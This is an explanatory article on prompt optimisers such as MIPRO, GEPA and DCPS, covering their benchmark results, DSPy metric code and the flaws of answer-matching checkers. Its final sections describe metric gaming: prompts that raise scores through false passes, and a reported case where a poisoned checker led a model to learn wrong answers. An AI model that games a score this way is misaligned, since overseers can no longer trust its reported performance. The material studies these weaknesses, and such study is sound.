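MIPRO needs the surrogate because there are too many combinations to test. In the HotpotQA experiment, each of the two modules had 30 instructions and 30 sets of demonstrations, which makes 810,000 combinations. The budget allowed about 300 mini-batch trials.

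The proposer sometimes writes instructions that fit only one example. One candidate for HotpotQA told the query module to find the director of a film that had helped lead Steven Spielberg to set up an animation studio. It scored slightly below the seed prompts, and the search did not select it. But on ScoNe, a set of logic puzzles with nested negations, the best instruction in one run described a detective and a suspect wearing gloves, and it raised the training score from 57.0% to 65.4%. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suggest that such an instruction may work because it acts as a demonstration.

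### Assigning credit among modules

The metric scores only the program's final output. If the HotpotQA program answers wrongly, the fault may lie in the query prompt, the answer prompt or both. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared several ways of working out which prompts contributed to a score.

The most cautious approach is to change one module at a time. This takes many rollouts, and a better query prompt may not raise the score until the answer prompt improves too. In early trials it did no better than the other methods. A second approach extends OPRO by giving each module's instruction the whole program's score, as if every module had contributed equally. A third gives the proposer the instructions for all modules and the program's scores, and has it infer what helped. This added complexity without any apparent gain.

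MIPRO leaves the question to its surrogate, a method known as the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator. In simplified form, it divides past trials into a high-scoring group and the rest, and rates each option $v$, such as one instruction for the query module, by the ratio

$$r(v)=\frac{\ell(v)}{g(v)}$$

Here $\ell(v)$ is the share of high-scoring trials that used the option, and $g(v)$ is the share of the other trials that used it. Suppose the optimiser has run twenty trials and puts the best five in the high-scoring group. One query instruction appears in three of those five and in three of the other fifteen, so its ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3. An answer instruction that appears in one of the five and three of the fifteen has a ratio of 1, which gives no reason to favour or avoid it. The optimiser tries options with high ratios more often. The version in MIPRO also considers options jointly, because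 a query instruction may work well only with certain demonstrations in the answer module.

Pooling the trials matters because each one is noisy. For a program that gets about half its answers right, a score from 35 examples has a standard error of roughly 8 percentage points. But the surrogate can only choose among instructions the proposer has already written, so what is learned during the search isn't used to write better ones.

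### The 2024 results

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven programs with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, as the target model. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the instructions. The table gives average test scores over five runs. The main baseline, random search, tries different sets of bootstrapped demonstrations and leaves the instructions unchanged.

| Program | Modules | Before optimisation | Random search | MIPRO |
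|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe (logic puzzles) | 1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | 2 | 36.1 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA with format rules | 2 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 4 | 25.3 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Iris (flower species) | 1 | 40.9 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris with a misspelt seed prompt | 1 | 32.0 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease | 2 | 26.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

MIPRO came first on five of the seven, though its lead on HotpotQA was not statistically significant. It scored below random search on Iris and heart disease, probably for different reasons. On Iris, MIPRO beat random search on the 75 training examples (98.4% to 95.2%) but scored lower on the test examples, which suggests overfitting. On heart disease, it scored lower on the training examples too. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues think this was because the seed prompt gave no criteria for a diagnosis and the proposer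 could not infer them.

The largest gain came on the version of HotpotQA with format rules. Answers had to be in lower case if they named a person, end with "Peace!" if they were dates, and follow other rules for places and everything else. The seed prompt stated these rules, but a few demonstrations could not illustrate them all. Tuning the instructions alone reached 14.6%, more than random search achieved with demonstrations.

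Elsewhere, demonstrations usually helped more than instructions, and random search over demonstrations beat the best instruction-only method on five of the seven programs. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues infer that good demonstrations teach the model how to reason, as well as showing it the required format. The heart disease figures suggest that format mattered too. The task has only two possible answers, so a score of 26.8% is well below chance, and many of the original outputs may not have been a plain yes or no.

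The evidence for the surrogate itself is weaker than the overall results suggest. When Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used it to choose only demonstrations, it beat random search by 2 points on ScoNe and by 0.4 points each on HotpotQA and HoVer, but only the ScoNe difference was significant. When they optimised only instructions, the extended OPRO, which gives every module the same credit, beat MIPRO on ScoNe and HotpotQA but did slightly worse on HoVer.

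### Writing a metric

In DSPy, a metric is an ordinary Python function. It receives a training example and the program's output, and returns a number or a yes-or-no verdict. For the shop's sorting task, exact match takes two lines:

```python
def exact_match(example, output, trace=None):
    return output.category.strip().lower() == example.category.lower()
```

DSPy's built-in version is slightly less strict. It ignores capitalisation, punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the", according to DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation*. It would still reject "Category: other" when the reference is "other".

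If the shop wants the program to write replies to customers, it can use an LLM judge. In DSPy, the judge is another module with its own signature, and the metric calls it:

```python
class CheckReply(dspy.Signature):
    """Does the reply give the customer every fact in the staff's notes?"""
    notes: str = dspy.InputField()
    reply: str = dspy.InputField()
    verdict: bool = dspy.OutputField()

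judge = dspy.Predict(CheckReply)

def judged_reply(example, output, trace=None):
    return judge(notes=example.notes, reply=output.reply).verdict
```

The optimiser uses both functions in the same way, but the judge's verdict depends on how the programmer words the question. This judge's question covers only missing facts, so it will probably pass a reply that includes every fact in the notes but also promises a refund the shop never offered. DSPy's built-in CompleteAndGrounded judge checks whether the response includes the content of the reference and whether the retrieved passages support the response.

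A module with no model of its own uses the default, which MIPROv2 sets to the target model while it runs the program. The judge above has no model of its own, so the target model would grade its own replies. DSPy's tutorial *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization* describes a judge as usually a larger model, but the programmer has to assign that model.

The third argument, `trace`, lets a metric be stricter about demonstrations than about scores. DSPy's built-in judge SemanticF1 asks a model to estimate precision $P$, the share of the response that the reference supports, and recall $R$, the share of the reference that the response covers. It combines them as

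$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

SemanticF1 gives a response with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 a score of 0.64. When MIPROv2 compares combinations, it calls the metric without a trace and uses that score directly. When it gathers demonstrations, it supplies the trace, and SemanticF1 returns only pass or fail. The default threshold is 0.66, so this response would not become a demonstration. An example in DSPy's *Metrics* treats tweets the same way. A correct but dull tweet scores half a point, but only a correct and engaging one can serve as a demonstration.

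The documentation recommends starting with a simple metric and improving it after looking at real outputs. For long outputs, it suggests a small program that checks several properties, usually with the help of a judge. This conflicts somewhat with the advice to avoid metrics that vary from run to run, and programmers who need a judge have to accept some variation. DSPy's *Where to go next* also advises checking that a metric captures what matters before optimising against it. For example, the tutorial's first metric gives a haiku 0 if it names the season and 1 if it doesn't, so an empty output would score 1.

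### The optimisers DSPy offers now

The API index of DSPy lists twelve optimisers, which differ in what they change.

| What changes | Optimisers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | LabeledFewShot, BootstrapFewShot, BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch, KNNFewShot |
| Instructions | COPRO, GEPA |
| Instructions and demonstrations | MIPROv2, InferRules, SIMBA |
| The model's weights | BootstrapFinetune |
| Combinations of optimisers or programs | BetterTogether, Ensemble |

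KNNFewShot picks demonstrations for each input by finding similar training examples. InferRules has a model turn the demonstrations into written rules, which a programmer can read and edit. SIMBA has a model analyse results from mini-batches and write new instructions and examples, according to the software company LangWatch.

DSPy's guidance on choosing an optimiser is based mainly on the amount of data. It suggests BootstrapFewShot for about ten examples, the random-search version for fifty or more, and MIPROv2 for users with at least 200 examples who can run forty or more trials. A simple run typically costs about two dollars and takes ten minutes, though large models or datasets can raise the cost to tens of dollars.

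MIPROv2 is no longer the first choice. The current tutorial teaches GEPA and lists MIPROv2 among the alternatives for tasks that GEPA does not suit. *Optimizing prompt instructions*, a chapter in a Manning book, reports that people now generally consider GEPA and SIMBA, both introduced in DSPy 3, the strongest of the optimisers. GEPA also requires more work from the metric's author, because it can use written feedback on each output as well as a score.

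## GEPA: learning from written feedback, and tests against simpler methods

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) is a prompt optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its proposer reads a written account of each result as well as the score. Written reflection did not help GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in tests by Tang and colleagues a year earlier, but newer models seem to make better use of it. Several groups have since asked how much of GEPA's success comes from reflection and evolution, and how much from simply trying many prompts.

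### One round of GEPA

GEPA first scores the seed prompt on the whole selection set. It then repeats these steps until it has used up its rollout budget:

1. **Pick a parent.** The program draws one prompt from the pool of prompts kept so far. At the start, the pool holds only the seed prompt.
2. **Run a minibatch.** It runs the parent on three training examples and records a trace of each run, including any reasoning and tool calls.
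3. **Collect feedback.** A feedback function, supplied by the user, returns a score and a comment for each example.
4. **Rewrite one prompt.** The proposer reads the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the comments, and writes a new version. In a program with several modules, GEPA takes the modules in turn and changes one per round.
5. **Check the minibatch.** The program runs the new version on the same three examples. If the average score has not risen, it discards the new version.
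6. **Score the survivor.** Otherwise, it runs the new version on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

In the shop example, suppose candidate A is the parent and one of the three messages is "The kettle arrived cracked and I want my money back." The target model answers "billing" and scores 0. The feedback function can add the comment "Wrong: the staff chose returns, because the customer is rejecting the item." The proposer writes a rule about rejected items, and the new prompt gets all three messages right, up from two with A. GEPA then scores the new prompt on the selection set.

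Many metrics produce useful text while computing a score, such as a compiler's error messages or a list of the requirements that an output failed. People can also write explanations for the training examples. In a program with several modules, the feedback can cover each module separately, which helps the proposer locate where a run went wrong. MIPROv2 has to infer this from the scores of many trials.

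GEPA instructs the proposer to include in the new prompt any specialised facts about the task that appear in the feedback and any general strategy that worked. The resulting prompts can be long. For one search step in HotpotQA, the seed prompt was a single line asking for a query. GEPA's version explained that the query should target what the first search had missed, and gave examples. In one, the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

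### Choosing a parent one example at a time

GEPA compares prompts on each selection example separately, because always revising the prompt with the best average would neglect prompts that handle cases the best one gets wrong. The table shows four of the shop's messages, with candidates A and B from the earlier example and a new candidate C. Candidate C includes an instruction to answer with one word only and the sentence "If the customer wants a fee refunded, answer billing."

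| Message | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my parcel? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I sent the coat back two weeks ago. Where is my money? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The courier left the box in the rain and I don't want it now. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| I paid for next-day delivery and it took a week. Refund the fee. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

GEPA picks the next parent as follows:

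1. It finds the top scorers for each message. All three prompts tie on the parcel, B leads on the coat and the box, and C leads on the fee.
2. It removes any prompt that another one equals or beats on every message and beats on at least one. Candidate A drops out because B does at least as well everywhere. The prompts that remain form the Pareto frontier.
3. It counts the messages on which each remaining prompt has the top score, ties included. B has three and C has two.
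4. It draws the parent at random, with odds in proportion to those counts.

If $f_k$ is the count for prompt $k$, the chance of drawing it is

$$P(k)=\frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}$$

B therefore becomes the parent 60% of the time and C 40%, although C's average is much lower. A revision of C may keep the rule about fees and add one about returned goods. But a prompt can also stay on the frontier through one lucky answer, because GEPA runs each prompt only once per selection example.

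### Text shapes the prompts, but numbers decide which survive

The written feedback influences only what the proposer writes. Scores alone determine whether a new prompt passes the minibatch check, how often it becomes a parent and whether GEPA returns it at the end. If the metric rewards the wrong thing, GEPA can discard a better prompt because it scores lower, however good the feedback is.

Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score to show how much depends on it. They used GEPA to search for a prompt that stated the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins into the instructions, and reduced accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most answers ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of a number.

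The minibatch check is a weak filter because it uses only three examples. If the old and new prompts each have a 50% chance of getting any example right, the new one will pass about 34% of the time by luck. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026), in *AdaGEPA*, examined 458 new prompts that had passed the check, from runs of GEPA and some experimental variants. On the full selection set, 51% scored higher than their parents, 12% scored the same and 37% scored lower. For standard GEPA alone, 57% scored higher. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence of a prompt's quality, though the check may still be useful, since the prompts it rejected might have done worse.

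The full selection set is a better test, but scoring prompts on it uses most of the budget. On HotpotQA, GEPA had 300 selection examples and a budget of 6,871 rollouts, enough to score at most 21 new prompts on the full set. Across the benchmarks, it needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on training examples to reach its best result.

### Results on six benchmarks

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks. Their appendix describes the tasks and the comments that the proposer received.

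| Benchmark | Task | Basis of the score | Comments to the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions using several Wikipedia articles | Reference answers | Documents still to find |
| HoVer | Find the documents needed to check a claim | List of correct documents | Documents found and missing |
| IFBench | Obey exact rules about the output, such as using a word three times | Programs that check each rule | Rules met and broken |
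| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | Known answers | None described |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics questions | Known answers | None described |
| PUPA | Use an outside model's help without revealing personal details to it | Quality and privacy scores | The two scores |

Only PUPA appears to depend on an LLM judge. The appendix does not mention the judge, but *PAPILLON* (2024), which introduced PUPA, describes using one to decide whether a rewritten request leaks personal details. People checked the judge's verdicts on 50 requests. In 71.4% of the cases where most of them disagreed with the judge, the judge had reported a leak that was not there. False alarms are safer for privacy than missed leaks, but they may encourage an optimiser to remove harmless details.

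The next table gives the average test scores with and without PUPA. The target models were Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial one. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. TextGrad is another optimiser that uses written criticism.

| Method | Qwen3 8B, all six | Qwen3 8B, without PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, all six | GPT-4.1 Mini, without PUPA |
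|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 45.23 | 38.12 | 53.03 | 47.93 |
| GRPO | 48.91 | 41.43 | not tested | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 41.10 | 58.67 | 53.73 |
| TextGrad | not tested | not tested | 59.14 | 53.83 |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 47.44 | 65.22 | 59.37 |

GEPA's average gain is 9.6 points on Qwen3 8B and 12.2 on GPT-4.1 Mini. Without PUPA, the benchmark scored by a judge, the gains are 9.3 and 11.4 points, so the overall result does not depend on the judge. For the same reason, these benchmarks provide little evidence of how well GEPA works when a judge scores open-ended writing. The gains are also uneven. HotpotQA alone accounts for about 5 of the 12 points on GPT-4.1 Mini.

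GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, while GEPA used 3,936 on average. GEPA scored higher on five of the six benchmarks, though by only 0.7 points on LiveBench-Math. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, 38 to 32. That test has thirty problems, each attempted five times, so the difference is just under two problems. The amount of reinforcement learning was also modest. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, and in their main comparison GRPO trained only a small set of added weights. When GRPO trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer, the gap between the two methods was similar.

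GEPA used roughly as many rollouts as MIPROv2 and cost slightly more ($86 compared with $76 for all six benchmarks on GPT-4.1 Mini). It beat MIPROv2 without using demonstrations, even though demonstrations had helped more than instructions in the 2024 experiments. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the change partly to newer models that follow instructions better. Prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B also worked well on GPT-4.1 Mini, where they averaged 62.03, more than MIPROv2 achieved by optimising for that model directly. An optional step called Merge, which combines prompts from different branches of the search, raised GEPA's average on GPT-4.1 Mini to 66.36 but lowered it on Qwen3 8B.

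To test the Pareto selection, Agrawal and colleagues replaced it with simpler rules on Qwen3 8B and four of the benchmarks. The seed prompts averaged 48.84. Always revising the best prompt raised the average to 54.89, keeping a pool of the best four raised it to 53.95, and Pareto selection raised it to 61.28. In one search tree, the version that always revised the best prompt found one improvement, then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to refine it. Chance variation in the test questions would not usually produce a lead of more than six points. But the published scores have no error ranges, so it is unclear how much repeating the searches would change the result.

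### DCPS: no reflection and no evolution

In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen tested how well an optimiser can do without GEPA's main features. The method, Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS), is close to a repeated version of APE:

1. Draw a few training examples at random.
2. Show them to the proposer and ask for a prompt.
3. Score that prompt on a fixed selection set.
4. Keep it if it beats the best so far, and start again.

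The proposer receives no earlier prompts, scores or mistakes, so it cannot build on previous attempts. Chen ran DCPS and GEPA on the same six benchmarks with the same two models. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Benchmark | Seed prompts | GEPA | DCPS | GEPA's rollouts | DCPS's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.10 | 65.00 | 59.00 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| HoVer | 40.33 | 49.67 | 54.67 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
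| IFBench | 48.13 | 49.83 | 51.53 | 3,593 | 620 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.80 | 64.21 | 59.52 | 1,839 | 620 |
| PUPA | 80.81 | 90.10 | 94.09 | 2,426 | 920 |
| Average | 50.20 | 61.14 | 61.14 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

DCPS and GEPA have the same average score on GPT-4.1 Mini, although DCPS used 55% fewer rollouts and cost 32% less. The tie comes from differences that cancel out, and Chen warns against reading it as proof that the methods are equivalent. On Qwen3 8B, DCPS averaged 62.05 and GEPA 62.46.

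The budgets were smaller for DCPS and also uneven. DCPS first ran on HoVer with 620 rollouts and scored 45.67. Chen judged this budget too small and instead reported a longer run with as many rollouts as GEPA. With the first run, DCPS's average would have been 59.64. Without HoVer, DCPS averaged 62.4 and GEPA 63.4, and DCPS used about a fifth as many rollouts.

Each result also comes from a single run, and where Chen had several runs, the table shows the one with the best selection score. Some differences between the methods are small enough to be due to chance. If Chen's LiveBench-Math test set is the same size as in the original GEPA experiments, about 123 questions, GEPA's lead there is about six questions.

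The starting scores differ from those in the GEPA paper as well. Qwen3 8B scored 47.33 on AIME-2025 with Chen's seed prompt, but only 27.33 in the original experiments. DCPS's scores can therefore be compared only with Chen's own runs of GEPA. Those runs support one of the GEPA paper's findings, that GEPA improves on the seed prompts. It gained 10.9 points on GPT-4.1 Mini and 11.4 on Qwen3 8B.

Reading the failures may sometimes lead GEPA to write prompts that are too specific. On PUPA, its prompts came to 6,074 characters and included exceptions drawn from particular training examples, which Chen says did not carry over to the test requests. DCPS's prompts came to 1,459 characters and relied on one general rule about removing personal details. GEPA did better on HotpotQA, where the extra length of its prompts may have helped. Giving DCPS six times as many rollouts on HotpotQA narrowed GEPA's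 lead from 6 points to 1.3 on GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not help on Qwen3 8B.

### Revising a single prompt

*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) keeps the feedback but removes the population of prompts. A proposer repeatedly revises a single prompt after reading feedback from its rollouts. Chang and Chen report that this method matches or beats GEPA with fewer rollouts, and that its advantage grows with the strength of the proposer. They suggest that a proposer that reasons well has less need for an elaborate search. In interactive games, the method performed about as well as GEPA, while GRPO did better on some tasks. They call these results preliminary.

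*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) also reports good results from a simple search. In each of ten rounds, its basic method sends the proposer the best prompt so far with a summary of its errors, asks for three varied rewrites, and keeps the best one if it improves on that prompt. The method scored 85.5% on writing financial formulas, compared with 71.5% for GEPA. It also scored higher than GEPA on labelling financial terms (77.5% to 73.5%) and on tasks in simulated phone and computer apps (78.0% to 64.9%).

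Much of these margins may come from the choice of proposer. Zhu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their three methods and describe the proposer as matched only among those three, so comparing them with each other is fairer. Their most complex method, a team of agents that writes and runs code to diagnose errors, scored within about one point of the simple search on all three benchmarks.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, ran the most detailed test of what revision and feedback each contribute. In some runs the proposer revised the best prompt so far, while in others it restarted from the seed prompt every round and carried over nothing it had learned. They crossed this choice with different kinds of feedback. Their experiments totalled 1,750 runs, and they registered the hypotheses for each batch in advance.

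The table gives average accuracy on held-out examples for seven tasks, with GPT-4.1 Mini as both proposer and target model. In two of the tasks, the proposer revised a short Python program instead of a prompt.

| What the proposer sees | Always revises the seed | Revises the best so far |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 51.5% | not tested |
| The first four failures | 63.3% | 94.6% |
| Four random examples, right or wrong | 68.6% | 88.6% |
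| A summary of all failures, with correct answers | 78.9% | 92.8% |

Fuller feedback helped a lot when the proposer always started from the seed, but four raw failures were enough when it revised the best version so far. Each revision still solved most of the cases solved before, so the list of failures gradually shifted to new ones. The summary of all failures brought faster gains at first, but its advantage had disappeared by the fourth round. AdaGEPA, which replaces one of GEPA's three feedback examples with one chosen to expose a weakness, shows a similar pattern. In ten paired runs on a dialogue task, it led standard GEPA by 1.6 points halfway through the budget and was level at the end.

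These results seem to conflict with DCPS, which never revises anything and still matched GEPA's average. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Yang and Shi built most of their tasks by leaving rules or category names out of the seed prompt, so the proposer had to collect them over several rounds. On a date-formatting task that the model could already solve without feedback, revising the best prompt added nothing. On two public benchmarks, it added 8.8 points on average, nearly all from one task. The held-out sets were also small, with 12 to 72 examples each.

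### One sentence in the request to the proposer

Yang and Shi also compared GEPA with their simple loop, which shows the proposer four failures and revises the best prompt so far. Both methods had the same limit on calls to the target model. The simple loop matched or beat GEPA on four of five tasks and trailed by less than a point on the other. It also used far fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. The proposer's reflection accounted for 2 to 15% of GEPA's tokens, and nearly all the rest were used to check prompts.

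GEPA did much better than the simple loop on Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' questions into categories. It got 66.4% of the held-out questions right, compared with 37.2% for the simple loop. The seed prompt did not list the twelve categories, so the target model could learn them only if the proposer copied them from the feedback into the prompt. GEPA's final prompts included nine of the twelve on average, while the simple loop's included between five and six.

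The cause appeared to be that GEPA's instructions to the proposer requested specialised facts, while the simple loop's did not. Yang and Shi added one sentence to the simple loop's instructions, telling the proposer to copy every task-specific fact from the feedback into the prompt. The simple loop then reached 85.6% with less than half of GEPA's tokens. They wrote this sentence after looking at the failed runs, which gave the simple loop an advantage GEPA did not get. The same sentence lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 59.2% on a task about translation errors, where the seed prompt already listed all the options.

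### Whether written criticism works like a gradient

Some prompt optimisers treat written criticism as a "textual gradient". In ordinary machine learning, a gradient is a calculation of how each of a model's numbers should change to reduce its error. TextGrad and similar methods imitate this with three requests to a language model:

1. How should this answer change to get a better evaluation?
2. How should the prompt change to produce that better answer?
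3. Rewrite the prompt accordingly.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether written feedback works like a gradient. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. They did not test GEPA, but GEPA also relies on a model's comments about failures.

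Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones and found no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three tasks. If criticism worked like a gradient, the wrong answers should have led to worse prompts. The model never learned the wrong answers, and training for ten passes over thirty examples did not produce overfitting. Asking for a new prompt in one step usually worked about as well as the three-step method, though the three-step method did better on the logic puzzles in one setting.

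Melcer and colleagues' evidence is strongest for runs that accepted every new prompt without checking it. They made thirty of these runs per setting, which gave them a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. They made only five runs per setting of the version that tests new prompts on a selection set, as GEPA does, which gave them a 12% chance. Wrong answers might therefore do harm in optimisers that test new prompts this way, and the experiment could have missed it.

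They attribute this to the optimiser mostly finding general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer short. One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles included the rule that every puzzle has a definite answer. This is false, since the correct answer is sometimes "unknown", but it raised the model's accuracy because the model had been choosing "unknown" too often. The rule came from an LLM critic that had misjudged a puzzle.

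Trying more prompts also helped. On the same puzzles, choosing from five new prompts per round gave significantly better results than accepting each new prompt unchecked, but checking a single new prompt did not. This fits Chen's finding that proposing and selecting prompts can account for much of an optimiser's gain.

Feedback was still useful in these experiments. On the arithmetic task, prompts based on feedback beat prompts from a model simply asked to improve the instruction. The results with wrong answers also don't apply to every task. On Banking77, the proposer has to learn the category names from the feedback, so wrong names would presumably end up in the prompt.

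### Which of GEPA's advantages hold up

GEPA still beat MIPROv2 in Chen's runs, by 4.3 points on GPT-4.1 Mini and 4.9 on Qwen3 8B. It also remains more efficient than GRPO for budgets of this size, and the simpler methods' results strengthen the case for trying prompt optimisation before reinforcement learning.

The case for Pareto selection is less certain. It rests mainly on the ablation with Qwen3 8B, and Yang and Shi did well by always revising the best prompt, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the proposer. However, their runs were much shorter, so their search had less time to get stuck. Chang and Chen suggest that strong proposers need less search, which would reconcile the two results, but the evidence on proposers is mixed. When Yang and Shi replaced GPT-4.1 Mini with the larger GPT-4.1 as the proposer on three tasks, accuracy did not improve.

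Written feedback is more clearly useful when it contains information missing from both the seed prompt and the target model, such as a company's category names or the document that a search missed. A user can get much of that benefit from a simple loop that shows the proposer a few failures with their correct answers. For tasks where the model mainly needs to be told the output format clearly, DCPS is a sensible method to try first, since outside HoVer it came within a point of GEPA's average with about a fifth as many rollouts.

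## Answer matching and keyword scoring: what the optimiser learns from them

Most of the experiments so far scored outputs by comparing them with a reference answer. String matching takes little compute and always gives the same output the same score. But an optimiser that maximises this score learns the form of the reference answers as well as the task, and the score alone doesn't show how much of a gain comes from each.

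### Four rules, four answers

Before comparing two strings, a program usually normalises them, for instance by removing capitals, punctuation and articles. Let $y$ be the normalised output and $r$ the normalised reference. Exact match is the strictest rule:

$$\mathrm{EM}(y,r)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y=r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Keyword matching gives 1 if the output contains a required word or phrase $k$, which is often the reference itself:

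$$\mathrm{KW}(y,k)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ contains } k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Pattern matching works the same way but looks for a template, such as any number followed by "days". Two other rules give partial credit for shared words. If $Y$ and $R$ are the words of the output and the reference, token F1 and Jaccard overlap are

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|Y\cap R|}{|Y|+|R|}\qquad\qquad J=\frac{|Y\cap R|}{|Y\cup R|}$$

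Token F1 counts repeated words separately, while Jaccard overlap usually counts each distinct word once. Programs often turn either score into a pass or fail with a threshold, such as 0.5.

Suppose a customer asks the online shop, "How long do I have to return these shoes?" The reference answer is "28 days", and the prompt tells the model to give only the period.

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Keyword "28 days" | Token F1 | Jaccard |
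|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four weeks | Yes, reworded | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 14 days, not 28 days | No | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| You can return them within 28 days. | Yes, in the wrong format | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

A false failure is a correct answer that the rule rejects, and a false pass is a wrong answer that it accepts. "Four weeks" is a false failure under all four rules. "14 days, not 28 days" is a false pass under the keyword rule. It also passes on both overlap scores at a threshold of 0.5, while the correct full sentence fails on both. Exact match rejects the full sentence too, but that is correct only if the shop needs the time period alone.

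Real scoring programs make the same mistakes. *Not One Belief* (2026) notes that its matching rule gives credit for "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the right answer is Edward Hopper. Kendre, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SMILE* that overlap scores can miss a small word that decides the meaning, as in "The cat is on a chair" and "The cat is under a chair". Without the articles, these sentences have a token F1 of 0.75.

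An optimiser can remove many false failures with an instruction such as "Give the period in days", which does the shop no harm. False passes are more dangerous because a prompt can raise its score by producing more of them. Under the keyword rule, for example, a prompt that made the model list every common return period would score very well without telling the customer which one applies.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an extreme case from reinforcement learning. Egashira and colleagues altered the checker for some arithmetic tasks so that it also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model trained with the altered checker had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker used in training worked properly.

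### Mathematics checkers mostly reject too much

Checkers for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers recognised only 86 to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they recognised just 35 to 58%. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that one checker recognised 92% of correct answers on one set of mathematics problems but 78% on another.

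Tiny differences cause many of these rejections. *TinyV* (2025) describes a checker that rejects an answer containing "∞" because the reference answer, otherwise identical, has "+∞". Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and ran four checkers on them. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient 95.2%. For one widely used checker, spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures. Models may not produce such variants as often as Xin did, so these figures are not error rates for real outputs.

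Xin also found a wrong answer marked correct. One checker allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000.

### GEPA on MATH-500

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) examined what GEPA gains from a checker like these. It used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the target model and Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer. The seed prompt told the model to solve the problem and put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box. A program extracted the last boxed expression, standardised its notation and compared it with the reference answer.

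GEPA selected prompts on a composite score that also rewarded format directly. For MATH-500 it comes to

$$s=0.65\,\mathrm{EM}+0.20\,f+0.15\,c$$

where $f$ is 1 if the output contains a readable boxed answer and $c$ is 1 if the call to the model succeeds. A wrong answer in a box therefore scores 0.35, while an empty output scores 0.15.

The winning prompt told the model to output only the boxed answer, to give exact values such as 12π instead of 37.7, and to put multiple-choice letters in brackets because the reference answers used brackets. It also contained a few reminders about mathematics, such as which surfaces certain equations describe. Exact match on 250 held-out problems rose from 0.852 to 0.908. Giummarra and colleagues then examined every problem where the result had changed.

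| Change from seed prompt to GEPA's prompt | Problems |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right: the seed prompt had produced no readable boxed answer | 12 |
| Wrong to right: the seed prompt's answer was equivalent but in different notation | 6 |
| Right to wrong: GEPA's answer was missing or cut off | 3 |
| Right to wrong: GEPA's answer had a different, wrong value | 1 |

No case was found where GEPA's prompt had corrected visibly wrong mathematics. Six of the 18 gains came only from differences in notation, so a checker that recognised equivalent answers would have given the seed prompt those points too.

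The other twelve are harder to classify. In each, the model had used all 4,096 tokens it was allowed and returned nothing visible, so nobody can tell whether its reasoning was leading to the correct answer. The limit includes hidden reasoning, so a rule about the visible answer does not fully explain why the model now finished. The new prompt probably shortened the reasoning too. A higher token limit might have let the model finish some of these answers without any optimisation.

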